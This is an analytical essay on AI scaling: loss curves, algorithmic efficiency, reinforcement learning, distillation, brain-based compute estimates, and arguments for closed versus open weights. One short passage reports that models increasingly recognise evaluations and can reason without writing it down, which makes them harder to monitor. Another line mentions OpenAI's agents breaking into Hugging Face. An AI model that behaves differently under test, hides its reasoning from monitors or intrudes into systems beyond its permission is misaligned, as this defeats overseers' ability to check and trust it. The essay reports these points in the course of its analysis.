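Part of the sevenfold acceleration is also a recovery from an unusually slow period. The drop of about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 equals more than three and a half years of progress at the earlier rate, so METR's first line averages one large early improvement with a nearly flat period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

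### GPT-4.5 and the pause in scaling

During the lull, OpenAI did train a much larger model, GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. It had a noticeably lower loss than GPT-4o, but many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reported that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

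Kaplan has since provided a way to compare loss with capability. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in response to Pachocki. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures from his article, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
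|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o, so the extra pretraining helped. But o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 beat Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the broad index, but OpenAI reportedly thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding. Customers had little reason to pay for a very large model that did worse at a common task.

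OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, reversed the trend towards larger runs. Each previous generation had used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before, and continuing the pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Many commentators concluded that scaling was over.

A shortage of chips explains much of the pause. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and for serving users, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a lab has to increase its capacity tenfold a year, which You considered unrealistic. Doing it every three years would still require almost fivefold annual growth. Meanwhile,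 labs had found that training models to reason was a cheaper way to improve them. Transformer called the result a pause in scaling, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

### The return of very large models

OpenAI had a competitive reason to return to pretraining. In late 2025, it appeared to be falling behind Google, whose Gemini 3 had been a success. According to The Information, OpenAI was developing a model codenamed Garlic in response. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. Another model, codenamed Spud, followed in about March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

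Anthropic's best-known large model of 2026 is Claude Mythos, which was initially available only to a restricted group. Its results caused alarm in May, when METR estimated that it could complete software tasks that would take a person up to about 16 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objected that METR's measure required success only half the time and covered only software. He also credited much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters instead of larger models, and noted that Mythos wasn't far above the trend on a broader index. His point about tools is a good reason not to attribute all of Mythos's abilities to its size. But tools can't explain OpenAI's falling loss, because a base model doesn't use them when it predicts text.

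Neither company has published the size of Mythos or Spud, so any parameter count for them is a guess. The best clue about Anthropic's models is Kaplan's disclosure, reported by IT之家, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and that many used far less.

Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If each chip averaged 100 trillion useful operations per second, about a third of its maximum, the total was roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By this estimate, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times GPT-4's compute. A few could have used much more, and Mythos could be one of them.

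Kaplan's article also contains some evidence that larger models behave better. Anthropic's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warned that the scores are hard to compare because the models are getting better at recognising tests. Stronger base models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

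OpenAI's largest planned training run would be larger still, but the company put it on hold in August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

### How much came from size

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, so it can't show how much of the improvement in 2026 came from larger models. Raschka wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Scale would explain the improvement if the new models lay on the old curve of loss against compute, but if they lay below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or data. Pachocki attributed the improvement mostly to research and compute, but didn't say how much each contributed.

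gw offers the most detailed reconstruction. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers went on finding improvements and it went on acquiring chips. When it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all those improvements in Spud and then use the spare chips for several larger runs. Outsiders usually estimate that a lab's biggest runs take three or four months, and five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the timing fits. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but argues that METR should have included it as the explanation to beat.

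If gw is right, the steep fall in loss is a one-off and should ease as OpenAI uses up its backlog of ideas and chips. If AI's contributions to research are causing it, the fall could continue or get steeper. Losses for models trained in 2027 should help to distinguish between these explanations.

Longer-term trends across the industry show roughly how much of the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, better hardware and higher spending together multiply compute by 3.75 a year, while better algorithms multiply its value by three. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for 45% of the growth, or 58% using the newer estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress.

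Anthropic's models suggest an even larger role for methods. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, five times GPT-4's compute would reduce the loss above the floor by only about a quarter. The Claude models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so for those trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, better algorithms, data and post-training must explain most of the difference. This weakens the simplest argument for the largest-model claim, which is that capability comes almost entirely from size. The claim could still be true, because labs may get their best results by applying the same methods to the largest models they can afford.

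### Different trends in loss and capability

Capability scores and OpenAI's loss began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. That change began in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast, but the company's models have gained points on its internal capability index only 17% faster than Epoch AI's earlier trend for the field.

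Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed on December 5 to explain the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. They suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Capability scores would then depend on this skill as well as on the base model, so a lab could raise its scores while its loss stays flat, or lower its loss without a matching rise in scores.

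*nostalgebraist's Shortform* applies similar reasoning to Anthropic. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reasoning training, which had sped up OpenAI's progress a year earlier. METR instead attributes Anthropic's acceleration mostly to the use of AI in research. If nostalgebraist is right, neither lab's faster progress would be good evidence that larger base models or automated research had been the main cause.

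### Doubts about the measurements

A change in tokenizer could partly explain the flat part of OpenAI's curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary called cl100k. GPT-4o used o200k, as OpenAI confirms in its documentation for the open-weight model gpt-oss. That vocabulary is about twice as large, which usually means fewer tokens for the same text and so a higher loss per token. If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.859 per cl100k token, a clear improvement on GPT-4.

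It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. A correction would make the years before 2026 look better and the later acceleration look smaller. It wouldn't remove the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its vocabulary again.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried more generally that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz thought an artefact possible but unlikely. Every model is tested on the same sample, so an unusually hard or easy one affects all the scores. This makes the differences between models more reliable than the absolute values. But a small sample could contain too much of one kind of code on which recent models happen to have improved.

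Code is also an unusual test of general ability. Raschka mentions that labs adjust the proportion of code in their training data, and a lab that increased it would probably lower its loss on code without improving as much at everything else. Testing models on several kinds of text would show how much this matters.

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model. This makes it less likely that low scores depend on something peculiar to OpenAI's training. Anthropic's curve also falls over time. Together these results are good evidence that pretraining is still improving, though they don't confirm the sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI.

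### Predicting abilities from loss

Labs can forecast a model's loss much better than they can forecast what the model will be able to do. Pachocki accepts that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and said that nobody on Earth had predicted this. Mowshowitz also questioned whether lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. Data, reinforcement learning and tools were improving over the same period, so lower loss would be correlated with new abilities even if it hadn't caused all of them.

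Not knowing the floor makes it even harder to estimate how much compute a future model will need. Suppose a lab wants to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.69, and that the loss above the floor falls with compute as in the corrected Chinchilla formula. If the floor is 0.50, the lab needs about six times the effective compute, which would take about nine months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. If the floor is 0.65, it needs about 290 times as much, which would take about two and a half years. Nobody knows which of these floors is closer to the real one for OpenAI's code, or what loss a superintelligent model would have.

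## How better methods reduce the size needed

A lab can increase its effective compute without buying chips by finding a training method that gets the same result with less computation. It can also get better results from the same base model through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better tools, or training on a stronger model's output.

OpenAI's models show how much a lab can gain this way. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the company's pretraining loss changed little, but the software tasks its models could complete became about 90 times as long, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates: four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and about six hours for GPT-5.2. METR's staff call the latest measurements extremely noisy, and their range for Claude Opus 4.6, released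 two months after GPT-5.2, runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even with errors that large, the increase since GPT-4 would still be very large.

To make GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on post-training a model smaller than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, so a larger base model doesn't explain the increase.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much training compute a given capability takes. If a test score that took 10²⁵ FLOP last year takes 2 × 10²⁴ this year, efficiency has risen fivefold. Researchers estimate how fast efficiency improves in two main ways. They can pick a score, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and see how fast that minimum fell. Or they can fit a statistical model to compute, capability and time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) helps with both by putting models on a single scale, even if they were never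 evaluated on the same tests.

The highest estimates below come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The tenfold figure is the best guess of Anson Ho, who reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
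|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study, pretraining only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, median of its trend lines | 16-fold | |
| MIRI, weighted average of its trend lines | 60-fold | |
| MIRI, author's overall expectation | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are wide because labs often don't disclose their training compute, and few tests stay useful long enough to show a trend. The estimates also measure different things. One reader of the MIRI post thought its figures were too high but still considered a threefold estimate too low, since a study of pretraining alone leaves out distillation and post-training.

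The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, provides a cleaner measurement on a tiny scale. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that the training time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two, a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. Better hardware can't explain any of that. But the volunteers tuned their methods to one small model, so many of the gains may not carry over to a frontier run.

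Ho finds a tenfold yearly gain hard to reconcile with how models have changed. That rate would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs aren't very different. Better data probably explains much of the gap. Early developers used largely unfiltered web pages, while later ones select text carefully and add synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they care about.

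Nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs $73 to train, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests that the factor of 600 might be the product of four gains: six from cheaper hardware, five from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that makes fuller use of the chips, and eight from better data. The split is a guess, and Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says he has no experience of training language models. He also notes that some of these gains have a ceiling, since a lab can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

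Ho's other explanation, that some methods save more compute in larger runs, is directly relevant to the largest-model claim. One study compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times, although the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP or below. Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the balance of parameters and data.

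If this pattern holds at today's scale, labs with small budgets gain less from a new method than labs with large budgets. Some of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms would also come from a few old ideas that became more useful as training runs grew, rather than from new inventions. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for any given result but widen the large labs' lead.

### Reinforcement learning

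Reinforcement learning improves a model by changing its existing weights, without making it larger. Early reasoning models, which labs trained this way, gave roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on difficult science and mathematics tests, according to figures Ho collected. On some benchmarks, that gain was as large as the one from the transformer.

The gains are strongest where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, but no acceleration on the fourth, which is based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that labs haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the result is a reason not to assume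 that reinforcement learning has improved everything as much as it has improved coding.

Some of the speed may also have come from how little compute labs first used for reinforcement learning. Suppose a lab uses 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. It can multiply its reinforcement learning compute by 100 and only double its total. Another increase of 100 times would take about 50 times that new total. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* considers this catch-up a plausible cause of the recent acceleration in METR's task lengths. If the catch-up stopped soon, its lasting effect would be to bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

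A lab that avoids building a larger model may still need more compute. Genewein and colleagues report that the stages after general pretraining have begun to use as much compute as pretraining itself, or more. The largest-model claim concerns both size and training compute, and reinforcement learning weakens the part about size much more than the part about compute.

### Inference compute and tools

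A smaller model can make up for its size by reasoning longer. With a tenth as many active parameters, a model can process about ten times as many tokens for the same compute, and can use the extra tokens to check its work or try another approach. Genewein and colleagues expect this trade-off to slow the growth in model size, since very large models need a lot of compute to reason at length.

Repeated attempts help too, if there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

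1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once. If the chance is one in a million, 100 attempts give it only a 0.01% chance, and the lab would need about a million attempts to reach 63%. More inference compute therefore helps when the model succeeds occasionally, but it is a poor way to get results that the model almost never produces. For those, a lab needs a better model or a way to break the problem into easier steps.

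Cost is another limit. If models had come to complete longer tasks mainly because labs spent more on each one, progress would slow when the bills became too large. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against that explanation for most of the recent gains. One way to check is to compare how fast cost and task length grow. If cost grows more slowly, models are getting cheaper relative to the human work they replace.

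Tools let a model hand off work it does badly. A small model can make mistakes when it multiplies two 20-digit numbers itself, but it can write a line of code that gets the exact answer. It can also look up facts in a database, so it needs fewer parameters to store them. But the model still has to decide which calculation to run and notice when the result makes no sense. A larger model can also use the same tools.

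### The falling cost of a fixed task

Together, these improvements quickly make yesterday's best results cheap. Genewein and colleagues work through an example in which investment in AI stops growing altogether. Better hardware and better algorithms for running models would still cut costs about 4.5-fold a year, which they round down to four. A workload that costs $1 billion in compute today would then fall in price as follows:

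| Years from now | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 6 | about $244,000 |
| 8 | about $15,000 |
| 10 | about $950 |

The six-year figure is $1 billion divided by 4,096 (4⁶). If the cost halved each year instead, the workload would still cost about $16 million after six years, and if it fell tenfold each year, the workload would cost $1,000. The prices that companies charge for a given test score have fallen more than fourfold a year since 2023. One study found falls of five- to tenfold a year and another found an average of 13-fold, though part of the decline comes from competition between sellers.

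Genewein and colleagues conclude that the work today's AI can do will probably become a commodity, even if the best models stop improving. They imagine almost anyone paying a few dollars for an AI run like the one that rewrote Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, in another programming language in under two weeks.

By this calculation, a lab with a thousandth of the leader's budget could afford the leader's current workload in roughly five years, because a fourfold reduction each year compounds to 1,024-fold over five years. A lab with a tenth of the budget would wait about 20 months.

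These figures don't show that the follower could have done the work first. The trend applies to tasks that someone has already completed at a known cost, so it can't be used to predict what a new ability will cost when it first appears. The leader can use the cheaper methods too, while the follower benefits from knowing that the task is possible, and perhaps from training on the leader's output. A small lab could still get ahead by finding a much better method and keeping it secret, as some of the new research companies hope to do, but falling costs alone don't make that more likely.

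When two sides compete, older AI abilities may not be enough, however cheap they become. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, where cheaper AI helps both attackers and defenders and gives both reason to use much more of it. A hospital that saves money by defending its network with last year's model may be poorly protected if attackers are using this year's.

### Large models as teachers

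In distillation, a large model (the teacher) produces training material for another, usually smaller, model (the student). The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers and train the student to reproduce them. A lab that controls both models can also use the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", ordinary text supplies only the word "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 95%, Sydney 4% and Melbourne 1%, which also tells the student which mistakes are nearly right. Training then minimises

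−Σ *p* ln *q*,

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. According to Ho, training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. A developer that had to train both models would need 103% of BERT's compute, so distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or the student will have many users.

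Distillation may also explain much of the fall in the cost of running models. Byrnes argues that as the largest models improve, labs distil them into better small ones, which then pass tests that used to require a bigger model. If he is right, a large part of the saving depends on the largest models continuing to improve.

Training a student only to imitate its teacher doesn't push it to surpass the teacher. The formula above reaches its minimum when *q* equals *p* for every token, which means the student has copied the teacher's errors along with its knowledge. Ho makes a related point about labs. If a lab's largest training run is 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets it get the same ability from a smaller run, but doesn't give it abilities beyond those of its best model.

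A student model can outperform its teacher when the lab improves the teacher's output before training on it, as AlphaZero did by searching ahead. With language models, a lab can let a model reason at length, keep only the answers that pass a reliable check, and train a new model to produce them directly.

A lab can also distil first and then use reinforcement learning. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If it did, o3 far outperformed the model it learned from, scoring 12 points higher on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 would then have contributed to that result even though customers had little use for it.

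### The modest-hardware view

Distillation requires an existing large model. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that superintelligence may need neither a large model nor help from one. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap from unimpressive AI to superintelligence.) He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one the brain uses, rather than from language models, however much labs scale or post-train them.

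Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. It has to grow from instructions that fit in the genome, which is small, so its learning algorithm can't be very complicated. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, science, computers and rockets, all with the same brain design. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't found, and that labs are making up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

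He guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person would need about one consumer gaming GPU, even for training from scratch. He also estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute labs were using for language models in 2022. If the comparison is GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a thousandth is 2 × 10²² FLOP. A GPU that sustained 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take about six years to do that much computation, and a few dozen GPUs would take a couple of months if the work could be divided among them.

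A direct comparison with the brain gives a higher figure. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound, because a program doesn't need to copy every detail of the biology. Estimates of that computation differ by several orders of magnitude. If we take 10¹⁵ operations per second as an illustration, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, which is less than half of what Marin used to pretrain its largest model.

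Byrnes also expects that getting from the new algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence will take little further research, perhaps zero to 30 person-years. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to train a superintelligence. He thinks this is probably 5 to 25 years away, though he isn't confident about the date.

### Replies to the modest-hardware view

Byrnes answers the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm by pointing out that simple ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. Its proof in November 2026 supports his point that a hard problem can have an undiscovered solution. But a mathematician working with Claude found the proof, which counts against Byrnes's prediction that language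 models will be no more important in finding the new algorithm than tools such as Google. If a leading lab's AI discovers the algorithm, large models will have been necessary to reach superintelligence that runs on a small computer.

*Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* disputes that a sudden leap in efficiency is available. It argues that brains are already reasonably close to the best trade-offs physics allows, that intelligence uses compute in predictable ways, and that progress is mostly smooth. A reader objected that people far outperform chimpanzees, whose brains presumably evolved under the same pressure for efficiency. But a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so scale could explain the difference as well as a better algorithm could.

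Others accept that human-level AI might eventually run on one GPU but expect the first version to need the world's biggest computing clusters and barely work. Most technologies became efficient only after they first worked. The brain shows that an efficient design is possible, but not that researchers will find it before they build an inefficient one. The brain also took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, which the calculation of a single lifetime's learning leaves out.

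A superintelligence would also be far more capable than a person. If one GPU could run the equivalent of one expert at human speed, doing the work of DeepMind's 20,000 experts ten times as fast would take 200,000 GPUs, or perhaps 50,000 if the copies worked day and night. Either would be a large data centre. Byrnes expects the algorithm to improve well beyond human level, which would reduce the number of GPUs needed, but the brain is not an example of such an algorithm.

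The modest-hardware view is strongest as an argument about what is possible, because nobody has built the algorithm it would need, and simulations based on current theories of the cortex are still toy models.

### Four readings of the largest-model claim

People who say that superintelligence will need the largest models can mean four different things, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

They may mean that a lab will need one of the largest models to reach superintelligence first. There is moderate support for this if current methods lead to superintelligence at all. Lower loss has repeatedly brought new abilities, and some methods seem to work better in bigger runs. But OpenAI made most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 without much lower loss, and o3 outscored the larger GPT-4.5. There is better evidence that the first lab will need a great deal of compute for experiments,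 reinforcement learning and inference than that its model will be the largest. A discovery of the kind Byrnes expects would make that much compute unnecessary.

A second possibility is that labs will need very large models to train smaller ones. A large teacher model clearly helps, and a small superintelligent model might well depend on one. It is much less certain that the teacher must be among the largest models in existence, because a mid-sized model can also produce better training data by reasoning for longer, at least when there is a way to check the results. If a lab released a small superintelligent model, that wouldn't rule out this possibility unless the lab also disclosed how it trained the model.

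If the claim is instead about running superintelligence, the support for needing large individual models is weak, because distillation, tools and longer reasoning all let smaller models do work that once took larger ones. But even one mid-sized model could use a great deal of hardware by reasoning for weeks.

Superintelligence is unlikely to always need models as large as the first one. Every estimate of algorithmic efficiency, including the most sceptical, shows that the compute needed for a fixed ability is falling, and the brain suggests that today's methods are far from the limit. If the first superintelligence cost $1 billion to run and costs fell fourfold a year, the same work would cost about $1 million five years later. The best system at that time might still be very large, and competitors would have to match it rather than the original.

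## Why the goal pushes labs towards closed models

A lab that expects superintelligence to require one of the largest models also expects to spend billions of dollars producing a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. At one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk and downloads in less than two hours over a gigabit connection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't release the weights of their best models, as Nolan noted in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (2026), partly for commercial reasons and partly because of what people might do with the copies.

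### Recovering the cost of training

A developer can earn back the cost of training a closed model because it alone decides who sells access to it. Once a model's weights are public, other companies can sell access without paying to train it, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* lists seven services that offer Muse Spark Open.

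Meta charges $20 per million output tokens for Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it keeps closed, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. If half the price covers the cost of running the model and training cost $1 billion, Meta would break even after selling 100 trillion output tokens. If it published the weights, a competitor could charge just over $10, leaving Meta almost nothing to recover the training cost. Larger models cost more to train, so a lab that believes the largest-model claim has more to lose by giving its model away.

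A company can still profit from a free model if it owns something that the model makes more valuable. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), compared this to a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore and gains from its own deposits even if other miners copy the method. He added that openness helps with recruitment, because researchers like to publish and build a reputation.

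Meta can fund its models from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land. At that rate, a year's advertising revenue is about twice what Meta planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to their models. But openness had a drawback even for Meta, whose open Llama models gave it influence among developers while rivals with closed models earned more from theirs.

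### Keeping a short lead

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months. He still considered a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" because customers want the most advanced model. A lab would lose that advantage at once if it published its best weights the day it finished training. Rivals could run the model, study its design, and distil it using the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. A closed service can withhold those probabilities.

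Rivals can also learn from closed models by collecting their answers and training on them, a practice called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). Zuckerberg wants to protect the practice, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Each position suits the company that holds it, since distillation helps companies like Meta catch up with the leaders.

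A lead that lasts only a few months gives a lab a reason to delay publishing a model, but not to withhold it forever. Once the lab has a better model to sell, it can open the previous one at little cost.

### Misuse of weights that nobody can recall

A lab can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't take back weights it has already published. This matters because labs are poor at predicting what a new model will be able to do. If testers discover a dangerous ability six months after launch, the developer can block the relevant requests if the model is closed, but can only warn people if the weights are public.

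Labs worry about this most in biology. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create a vaccine. A lab therefore can't remove the dangerous knowledge without harming medical research. The leading labs instead use software to detect and block suspicious requests, monitor accounts, and vet the people who want advanced capabilities. They can do this only while the model runs on computers they control. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reports that in June 2026 Amodei, Hassabis and Altman jointly called for laws against using AI to make bioweapons, and warned that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on many biotechnology questions.

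Closed models don't prevent all misuse. University of Cambridge research published in July found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as well as tools from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Irish Times reports that they used such tools in combat operations and to design explosive devices. A company can close an account when it notices such misuse, so the advantage of a closed model depends on how much misuse the company notices.

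The main reply is that open models also help defenders. Zuckerberg argues that more people can find and fix weaknesses in widely used open systems, and that the authorities will have more computing power than criminals and so benefit more from the same model. He cites the recent example of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July, which relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities while handling a security incident.

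The argument works better for software than for biology. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing. Bostrom worried about this kind of imbalance, in which engineering a destructive microorganism becomes cheap while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive.

Zuckerberg proposes tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments. He also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, though The Irish Times' sources cited the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with sarin in Tokyo in 1995. Zuckerberg says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear. A lab could change its strategy for a model it hosts, but not for weights it had already published.

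Another reply is that hardly anyone can run the largest models. Meta has weakened this argument by adapting Muse Spark Open to run on two Apple Mac Studio computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. The weights would need 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they must be compressed to fit. Few households own two such machines, but a small company or a criminal group could buy them, and anyone can pay to use a copy that someone else hosts.

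An attacker's hardware limits how much work they can get from a model more than it limits their access to it. Someone running one copy couldn't match a lab running a million. But one copy might be enough to answer a dangerous question, and the cost of running a given model keeps falling.

### Theft by foreign states

If the weights of a country's best model are public, a rival government can download it instead of having to steal it. Publishing them would also undercut the American export controls on chips, which Zuckerberg supports. A country with few advanced chips would struggle to train a frontier model, but running one takes far less computing power.

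Secrecy is worth less if someone steals the model anyway. A foreign intelligence service that stole a closed model would have it, while most researchers who might help defend against it would not. This is one reason Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive models on clusters with tightly restricted access. Secrecy is also worth less when other countries have similar models. Nolan describes the open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot as "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. Keeping American weights secret protects only the remaining gap, although a lab that expects its next model to speed up research may still consider a small gap important.

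### Bostrom's argument about the leader's margin

Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper contains the best-known argument that openness could make superintelligence more dangerous, apart from the risk of misuse. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He considered both how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend and how to ensure that whoever controls it serves the common good.

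He argues that if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front near the end of the race. The leader then has little time to spare. Suppose that making a system safe takes six months after the rest of it is finished. A leader with a year's margin can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's margin would lose the lead to a less careful developer if it did the same. The same problem arises if safety reduces performance. A lab that is far ahead could accept a safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least for a while, but a lab in a close race would lose if it did so.

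A larger field also makes it more likely that somebody will go ahead without safeguards. If each of *n* developers has an independent probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 10%, the chance is 27% for three developers and 88% for twenty. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why Bostrom thought a crowded race would be hard to restrain even if most participants were careful.

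Publishing weights goes further in one respect than the openness he discussed. A competitor that has only the algorithms still needs the chips to train a large model. With the weights, it could start by improving the finished model, though it would still need the chips to train a successor. If the largest-model claim is right, a leading lab could share some of its methods and keep part of its margin, but would lose much more of it by sharing the model.

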